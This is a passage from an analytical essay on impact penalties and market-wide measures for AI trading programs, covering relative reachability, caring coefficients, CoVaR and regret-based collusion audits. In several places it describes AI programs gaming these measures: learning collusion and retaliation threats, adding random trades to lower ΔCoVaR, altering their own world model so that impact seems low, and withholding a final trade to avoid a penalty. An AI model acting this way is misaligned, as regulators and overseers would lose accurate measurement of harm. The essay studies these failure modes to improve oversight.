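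Lindner and colleagues describe a similar fault in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste the plant produces. The controller may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A penalty on the amount of money that changes hands would likewise be the same whether or not the sellers wanted to sell.

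Under the simple version of relative reachability, the penalty for harming ten thousand investors would also be hardly larger than the penalty for harming ten. Suppose a program could trigger many investors' stop-loss orders independently. Each sale would halve the number of combinations of holdings that the program could still reach, so the deviation would be 0.5 after one sale, 0.75 after two and more than 0.999 after ten, out of a maximum of 1.

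### One hundred sellers

Suppose that 100 programs each sell some of the same asset, and each sale lowers the price by 1. Once the price falls far enough, a lender that holds the asset as collateral fails, which costs other people $1 million. A single-agent measure scores each program by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that program had done nothing and the other 99 had still sold.

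| Fall at which the lender fails | Fall without one seller | Charge to each seller | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | 99 | $1 million | $100 million |

If the lender fails at a fall of 50, removing any one seller changes nothing, so the measure attributes the loss to none of them. If the lender fails at a fall of exactly 100, each seller could have prevented the failure by staying out, so the measure counts the same $1 million loss 100 times.

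More accurate predictions can make the first problem worse. Suppose the programs sell one after another and the lender fails after the 50th sale. If each program assumes that nobody will sell after it, the 50th is charged the full $1 million. But if they all correctly predict the later sales, none of them is charged, because the next sale would have caused the failure even if the 50th program had not sold.

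Removing one program at a time works well when the effects add up. In the earlier example of twenty programs that each lowered a price by five cents, the charges correctly total a dollar. The method works less well when sales lead to further sales. In the example with fifty borrowers, bad news lowered the price by 4% and forced selling added another 4 percentage points. Removing any one borrower would have made the total fall about 0.16 points smaller. Fifty such charges add up to about 7.8 points, nearly twice what the forced selling added.

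One could instead ask who had the power to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of two colliding vehicles and assigns more responsibility to the one that could have avoided the collision entirely. No single seller has that power when the lender fails at 50, since at least 51 would have to stay out. US regulators described much the same situation in 2010, concluding that one firm's withdrawal might not matter much to the market but that many firms withdrawing at once could cause a liquidity crisis.

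Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do little or no harm alone. One robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor without trouble, but several at once block the corridor for people. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that single-agent methods do not apply here because they ignore the interactions that cause the harm.

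They also tested two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. Without any penalty, the robots spent about 40% of the time in harmful states. With a method based on changing one robot's contribution at a time, the figure was 39%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. A method adapted from one that treats other agents as part of the environment did worse, at 47%. Their own method, which divides the blame between the robots, reduced the figure to 10%.

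Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact, and proposed using this deliberately. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AI systems each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each system calculates its impact as if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss, so each coordinate seems to change nothing. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

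Trading programs could do something similar by accident if each calculated its penalty as if the others were idle. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing unwanted combined effects by making each system indifferent to the others' existence. This would not help with the 100 sellers, because a program that ignored the other 99 would predict a fall of 1 and no damage.

### Why collusion looks gentle

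A penalty on price movements would favour collusion over competition. In the earlier example, two traders who know that an asset is underpriced by $12 raise its price by $8 if they compete but by only $6 if they collude. The sellers lose more under collusion ($36) than under competition ($32), even though the price moves less.

The penalty could even produce the collusive outcome by itself. Suppose a designer charges each trader $3 for every dollar by which its own order moves the price. Each unit moves the price by $1, so a trader who buys x units while the other buys y now receives

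reward = x × (12 − x − y) − 3x = x × (9 − x − y)

The traders compete as if the asset were underpriced by only $9, and each buys 3 units, the same order each would place if they colluded perfectly. They don't need threats to hold their orders at 3 units, because the penalty removes any gain from buying more. For programs that share a learning bias against large orders, the penalty would discourage such orders further.

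Pricing programs raise a similar problem, because for them doing nothing means leaving the price where it is. Suppose both shops in the example charge $9 and one cuts its price to $8. Its rival's weekly profit falls from $150 to zero, which a measure of effects on others would count as a large deviation. If both shops keep charging $9, the deviation is zero, so the measure favors keeping the current price whether or not it resulted from competition.

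The attainable utility measure could make a learned threat of retaliation more effective. If one of the program's extra goals is to earn future profit, a price cut that would start a price war reduces its ability to achieve that goal. The program would then receive a penalty for the cut in addition to losing profit to retaliation.

A better baseline would be the competitive price, but sellers can't observe it. A rent-setting program would need a model of the whole local market, like the one Calder-Wang and Kim built to study RealPage, to calculate how far its rents deviate from the competitive level.

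Even with the right baseline, the penalty would have to be large, because the extra profit comes from the customers' loss. When both shops charge $9 instead of $8, each earns an extra $50 a week, which its customers pay. If the measure subtracts less than a dollar for each extra dollar that customers pay, the higher price still scores better. Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty weak enough to let a robot break eggs for an omelette, but a penalty that weak might also allow collusion.

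### Too strict or too loose

Lindner and colleagues distinguish between typical actions, such as moving around, and unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty can discourage unusual actions without much disrupting an agent's normal work. But if the surroundings are very sensitive to typical actions, a strict penalty stops that work too. Trading is a trading program's typical action, and in a fragile market a small trade can have large effects.

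The right penalty may lie in a narrow range. Suppose completing an order is worth $9,000 to its owner, and the order would lower the price by $1 in an ordinary market and by $2 in a thin one. If the scale factor is above 9,000, the program never trades. If it is below 4,500, the program trades in both markets. Between these values, it trades only in the ordinary market.

A designer could start with a very high scale factor and lower it until the program begins to trade. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one step could take an agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In this example, a designer who tried 10,000 and then 3,000 would skip the whole useful range. Krakovna and colleagues used about this spacing between values in their grid-world tests. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have gone too far, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that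 the designers do not.

Aldrich and colleagues suggested that any of millions of actions might have set off the flash crash. A program that could trace all such consequences would face a large penalty for almost any order, so better prediction would make it less willing to trade. Armstrong and Levinstein would count only predictable effects. In their example, an AI system gives an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, which changes the voter's choice and decides a very close election. They consider this a low impact because many minor events could have swung the election.

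This approach would let ordinary trading continue, but it would also excuse whichever order happened to set off a crash. A compromise is to charge each order for the risk it adds. An order that raised the chance of a $1 billion loss by one in a million would cost $1,000, whether or not a crash followed. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar measure that compares the probabilities of outcomes after averaging over outside disturbances, though in 2021 they knew of no method that did this. Applying it to markets would require good estimates of how each order changes the risk of a crash, and there have been few crashes to learn from.

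### What the measures would catch

Side-effect measures would work best on a single large order that visibly moves the price, because not selling is a safe baseline and one program causes most of the effect. The 2010 sale of E-minis and Citigroup's mistaken order are the closest examples. A penalty on price impact could have made a slower sale score better than a fast one, as long as the program's model predicted the impact.

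An ordinary model would probably have missed the harm in 2010, because the square-root rule predicts a much smaller price fall than the one that occurred. The program could therefore have sold at full speed with only a small predicted penalty. A model that tracked waiting orders would have had a better chance of registering the harm, since almost all the buy orders were gone by the time the exchange stopped trading.

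Citigroup's order was so large that even a crude model should have predicted a severe fall in prices, provided it had the correct order size. A penalty based on the field that misled the trader would have been far too small, although other parts of the same software had the true value.

At Knight, the count of filled shares never reached the part of Power Peg that needed it. If the router had estimated its effect on the market from the same count, it would have calculated that it had traded nothing, and its side-effect penalty would have stayed at zero throughout the 45 minutes.

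Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI system in their proposal calculates its own penalty. Naiff and Goel note that an agent has to use its own imperfect model of the world to estimate both the baseline and the deviation from it. They worry that a capable agent would have an incentive to change that model so that its impact seemed low. In Knight's router, a misplaced piece of code would have made the impact seem low without any such incentive.

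When the SEC announced its case against Knight, enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must examine each component of their systems and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". That advice would also apply to a side-effect measure. At Knight, a measure that ran outside the router could have used the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, since its figures were correct from the start.

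## Measures that look at the whole market

All the evidence that Knight's router had gone wrong was in Knight's own accounts, but evidence of crowded selling and collusion is spread across many firms. Researchers in AI safety, finance and competition policy have proposed measures that cover more of the market, though mostly for other purposes.

### Counting other people's results

Relative reachability and attainable utility protect an agent's own options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead add other agents' results to the reward:

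reward = α₁ × own reward + Σᵢ αᵢ × expected reward of agent i

Each α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much one party's results count. This version is for agents that act at the same time. When others act only after the agent has finished, the agent receives a single addition to its reward at the end, based on how well those others can then expect to do.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules, while the first learned what to do:

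| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent did | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key cost the first agent one point and saved the second agent 90, so even a tiny coefficient was enough.

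This reward needs no "do nothing" baseline, which is useful for judging market makers. On 6 May 2010, a market maker that paused would have scored worse than one that kept bidding, if its bids would have kept some investors from selling at absurd prices. Those investors' losses would also have stayed in the score after prices recovered.

The agent's behavior depends on which other agents it counts and how heavily it weights them. In another grid world, one agent owned a garden on the shortest path to the exit. The acting agent walked around the garden when the owner's coefficient was 1, but when the coefficient was 10 it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

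The two traders who know that an asset is underpriced by $12 face a similar choice:

| Whose profits and losses each trader counts | Units each buys | Price rise | Sellers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Its own and the other trader's, equally | 3 | $6 | $36 |
| Its own, and the sellers' at half weight | 6 | $12 | $0 |

Trading algorithms collude when their objectives include each other's profits. If their objectives instead count everyone's gains and losses equally, the total is always zero, because each dollar a trader gains comes from someone else. The algorithms then have no reason to choose one order over another unless one would cause a real loss, such as the failure of a lender.

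A trading program rarely has information about who is on the other side of its trades. An exchange could identify the accounts but would not know how much their owners can afford to lose. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not settle how an agent would get realistic estimates of others' prospects. They describe an earlier method in which the agent imagines swapping places with the other party. That might work adequately in a market, where nearly everyone wants more money, but it would ignore how much more a forced seller may need the money than a hedge fund does.

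Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because the penalty comes at the end. For example, a program with 75,000 contracts to sell could avoid the penalty by keeping the last one.

Caring coefficients also don't fully solve the problem of the 100 sellers, because they give a seller no reason to hold back when the lender would fail anyway. Dividing the blame among the sellers, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian did with their robots, would give each one a reason to hold back, but someone first has to measure the harm they cause together.

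### A firm's share of system-wide losses

Financial economists have tried to measure joint harm since the 2008 crisis. Banks commonly track their own value at risk (VaR), a loss they should exceed only rarely, for example in one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, proposed a version for the whole financial system:

ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the firm's loss equals its own VaR − system's VaR when the firm has a typical week

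Suppose the system's one-in-a-hundred loss is 4% when a certain fund has a typical week and 10% when the fund has a one-in-a-hundred bad week. The fund's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 6 percentage points. To compare firms of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply this by the firm's market value, so a $2 billion fund would score $120 million.

Anyone with share prices can calculate this measure for listed firms. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly returns for 1,823 US financial companies from 1971 to 2013. A regulator that wanted scores for individual trading programs would need each program's profits and losses, which firms do not publish.

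The measure suits crowded selling because it does not depend on what would have happened without one firm. If a large firm splits into 100 identical small ones, each has the same percentage score as the original. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such firms "systemic as a herd". The funds that lost money together in August 2007 could all have received high scores, but only if the "system" was defined as similar funds. A score based on a share index would have shown much less, because the index would have looked calm at first.

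Weekly data would also have missed most of the flash crash, since prices largely recovered within half an hour. Knight would probably have scored low on ΔCoVaR, because its loss did not coincide with losses across the financial system. The measure also cannot detect collusion, which produces steady profits.

The main objection to ΔCoVaR is that it measures correlation. Two funds that own the same shares will lose money in the same weeks even if neither fund's trades affect the other. Guntay and Kupiec (2014) argue in *Taking the risk out of systemic risk measurement* that the measure does not distinguish danger to the system from ordinary exposure to the market. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that ΔCoVaR does not establish cause and advise against using it as a regulatory target or to set taxes.

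A firm could also lower its score without making anyone safer. Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, showed this with a simple model in which returns follow the normal bell curve. For a one-in-a-hundred loss, the formula becomes

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × system's volatility × correlation between the firm and the system

Suppose the system's volatility is 3% a week. A small fund's return is the system's return plus the return on its own unrelated bets, which also have a volatility of 3%. Its correlation with the system is 0.71 and its ΔCoVaR is 4.9%. If the fund doubles its own bets, it becomes riskier and its exposure to the system stays the same, but the correlation drops to 0.45 and the ΔCoVaR to 3.1%. A trading program that learned to minimise its ΔCoVaR might therefore add random trades. Löffler and Raupach also found that when losses spread from one bank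 to others, the bank that spreads them tends to have a low ΔCoVaR.

Even without gaming, these measures are hard to estimate because there is little data on extreme losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier required at least 260 weeks of returns per firm, and the worst 1% of 260 weeks is two or three weeks. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2016), in *Can we prove a bank guilty of creating systemic risk?*, found that estimation error alone prevents regulators from reliably identifying the riskiest banks. *Nonparametric Inference for Extreme CoVaR and CoES* (2025) notes that CoVaR's definition also depends on a firm losing exactly its VaR. The chance of any exact loss is zero, so statisticians have to work from nearby cases or assume a particular pattern of returns.

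Estimates of ΔCoVaR also tend to be low in good years and jump once a crisis has begun, as the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics (2011) explained. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version from warning signs such as size, borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. They calculate that its values at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of firms' ΔCoVaR in the crisis that followed. For trading programs, useful warning signs might be borrowing and how far their holdings overlap.

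*Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) tries to get closer to causation by applying a method that infers from public market data which banks' shocks affect which others. The method assumes there are no feedback loops within a single period. But in a fire sale, funds hurt one another by selling, perhaps within minutes.

### Testing for profit left unclaimed

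Colluding sellers can reveal themselves by what they don't do. If both shops charge $9, either could earn an extra $50 this week by charging $8, and a competitive seller would take it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turned this into a test that a regulator could apply to a seller's records. The test estimates the seller's regret:

regret = highest average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p] over all rules σ

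Here p is the price the seller charged in each period, and σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge $8 whenever you charged $9". The calculation leaves rivals' past prices unchanged. If a seller's regret shrinks towards zero, no such rule would have earned it much more, and Hartline and colleagues treat that as evidence that the seller is not colluding.

The same calculation works for the two traders, with order sizes in place of prices:

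| Units each trader buys | Profit of each | Best order against the other's | Profit from that order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (full collusion) | $18 | 4.5 | $20.25 | $2.25 |
| 3.5 (partial collusion) | $17.50 | 4.25 | $18.06 | $0.56 |
| 4 (competition) | $16 | 4 | $16 | $0 |

Partial collusion is hard to detect by measuring regret. The traders who buy 3.5 units get three-quarters of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, but show only a quarter of the regret. A regulator that tolerated regret of up to $1 a round would not flag them.

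The test can detect learned threats because it keeps rivals' behaviour fixed, even though a real price cut can start a price war. If the calculation included retaliation, undercutting would look unprofitable and a colluding seller would have no regret. With rivals' behaviour fixed, the programs that Calvano and colleagues trained would fail the test, because either one could have gained in the short run by undercutting.

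The choice of replacement rules also affects which sellers pass. A weaker test checks only whether some single price would have earned more overall. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. Both charge 66 cents, but one can recognise customers who would pay neither seller more than 50 cents, and it charges them 30 cents. It earns so much from those extra sales that no single price would have earned more, so it passes the weaker test. It fails the full test because it would have earned more by charging 60 cents whenever it charged 66. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, proved that two sellers can sometimes both pass the weaker test while charging high prices, even when neither has private information.

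### What the audit needs

For each period, a regulator needs only the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the program chose that price. It does not need the program's code or its rivals' records. The regulator can use the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at other prices. Suppose a program charges $8 in a random tenth of periods and sells 100 units each time. To estimate sales if the program always charged $8, the regulator divides 100 by one tenth, counts 1,000 units in each of those periods and zero in the rest, and gets an average of 100 units per period.

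This works only if the program sometimes tries other prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang show how to add a small amount of random pricing to a program at little cost. The 2025 version of the test also covers programs that never use certain prices, but it assumes that sales at those prices would be as high as the data allow. The seller therefore has to produce enough evidence to clear itself.

The test can require a lot of data. With ten possible prices up to $1, each used at least 1% of the time, and a regret threshold of 5 cents, the formula requires almost 7 billion periods to guarantee 95% confidence. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would need nearly two million years. Much less data may be enough in practice, since Hartline, Wang and Zhang got useful estimates from a million simulated periods. Even so, they think the test is best suited to busy online markets.

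### Collusion it misses and mistakes it flags

A regulator has to test both sellers to protect customers, because high prices can survive when it tests only one. In the earlier example of a seller that picks $4 or $10 by tossing a coin, its rival learns to charge just under $10 and has almost no regret, so it would pass the test. The coin-tossing seller would fail, because it earns about $2 a week on average and could have earned nearly $10 by always charging slightly less than its rival.

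Unknown costs are a bigger weakness. A seller passes if its prices make sense for at least one cost the regulator considers plausible. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents, when competition would have led to 50 and 55. The first seller's estimated regret was 1.2 cents a period at its true cost of 10 cents, but only 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30 cents. With a threshold of 0.6 cents, the seller would have failed if the regulator knew its cost, but passed if the regulator thought 30 cents was possible. Regulators could probably estimate a petrol station's costs fairly well from wholesale prices, but a landlord's costs would be harder to estimate.

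An observer can't tell from trades alone whether traders are colluding, because the answer depends on what the traders knew about the asset's value. Two traders who buy 3 units each are colluding if they know that the asset is underpriced by $12, but competing if they believe it is underpriced by $9. Even if the true value later becomes public, a trader can say that it had expected a lower one.

The test also fails sellers who have only made mistakes. Dou and colleagues found programs that had wrongly learned to avoid large orders. These programs would leave profit unclaimed, just as colluding programs do. A program that trades less because of a penalty on price impact would do the same, so a firm could fail an audit for collusion by adding a side-effect measure. Even competing too hard creates regret. If one trader buys 5 units while the other buys 4, the first earns $15 when it could have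 earned $16, though the people selling to them lose less than under ordinary competition.

Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a program that optimises badly, since better ones are easy to find. That is a fair argument for banning such programs, but a weak one for concluding that the firm colluded. A regulator could at least check whether the more profitable price was lower than the one the seller charged, which would clear sellers whose only mistake was charging too little. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, presents the test as a way to find both badly designed programs and programs that have learned to retaliate.

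Some lawmakers would rather ban pricing programs from exchanging any information, even through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that a broad class of good learning programs can't always avoid doing so. A program that responds well to changing conditions will make choices that contain useful information about its rivals' behaviour. A complete ban could therefore rule out programs that compete well, though the proof relies on specially constructed games and doesn't show how often this matters in real markets. The researchers suggest testing sales data instead, giving legal protection to programs that pass, and looking more closely at software companies that serve several competitors.

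### Removing every copy at once

A joint counterfactual compares the actual market with one in which a whole group of programs is missing or behaves differently:

group's effect = harm in the actual market − harm with every program in the group replaced

Removing all 100 sellers saves the lender, so the group's effect is $1 million, counted once. That charge can then be split among the sellers, for example at $10,000 each. The same comparison would have shown the effect of the safety pauses in May 2010. One market maker that kept bidding might have made little difference, but if every firm had kept its program running, far fewer shares would have traded at absurd prices.

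The result depends on what replaces the programs. If both colluding traders disappear, the people who sold to them avoid a loss of $36. If two competing traders take their place, the loss falls only from $36 to $32. The $4 difference is the harm from collusion, and the other $32 comes from trading with better-informed traders. Simply removing a group of market makers would be even more misleading, because other firms would eventually replace much of the lost liquidity.

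Adrian and Brunnermeier note that causal claims require a specific model. Calder-Wang and Kim built one for rents, and their estimate of $25 a month comes from a counterfactual that covers all users of the same program together. They had 15 years of records and a market in which prices change slowly. Ross and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing random traders with language models in their simulated market.

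Simulating a real financial market would require much more. Researchers would have to know which orders came from copies of the same program, but exchanges record accounts, not software. The remaining traders would have to react to the change, including by withdrawing when prices fall quickly. Traders that learn would need time to adapt, and the result could depend on when researchers measure it, as it did when Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new rivals. Researchers would also have to run the simulation many times, because in a fragile market a small difference could determine whether a crash happens. Central-bank projects that simulate AI traders could supply some of these parts, but there are few real crashes to check the results against.

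Firms might respond by making each copy slightly different, so that no two programs count as part of the same group. Grouping programs by how similarly they trade would be harder to evade. It would also include programs that trade alike without being copies, such as language models from different companies.
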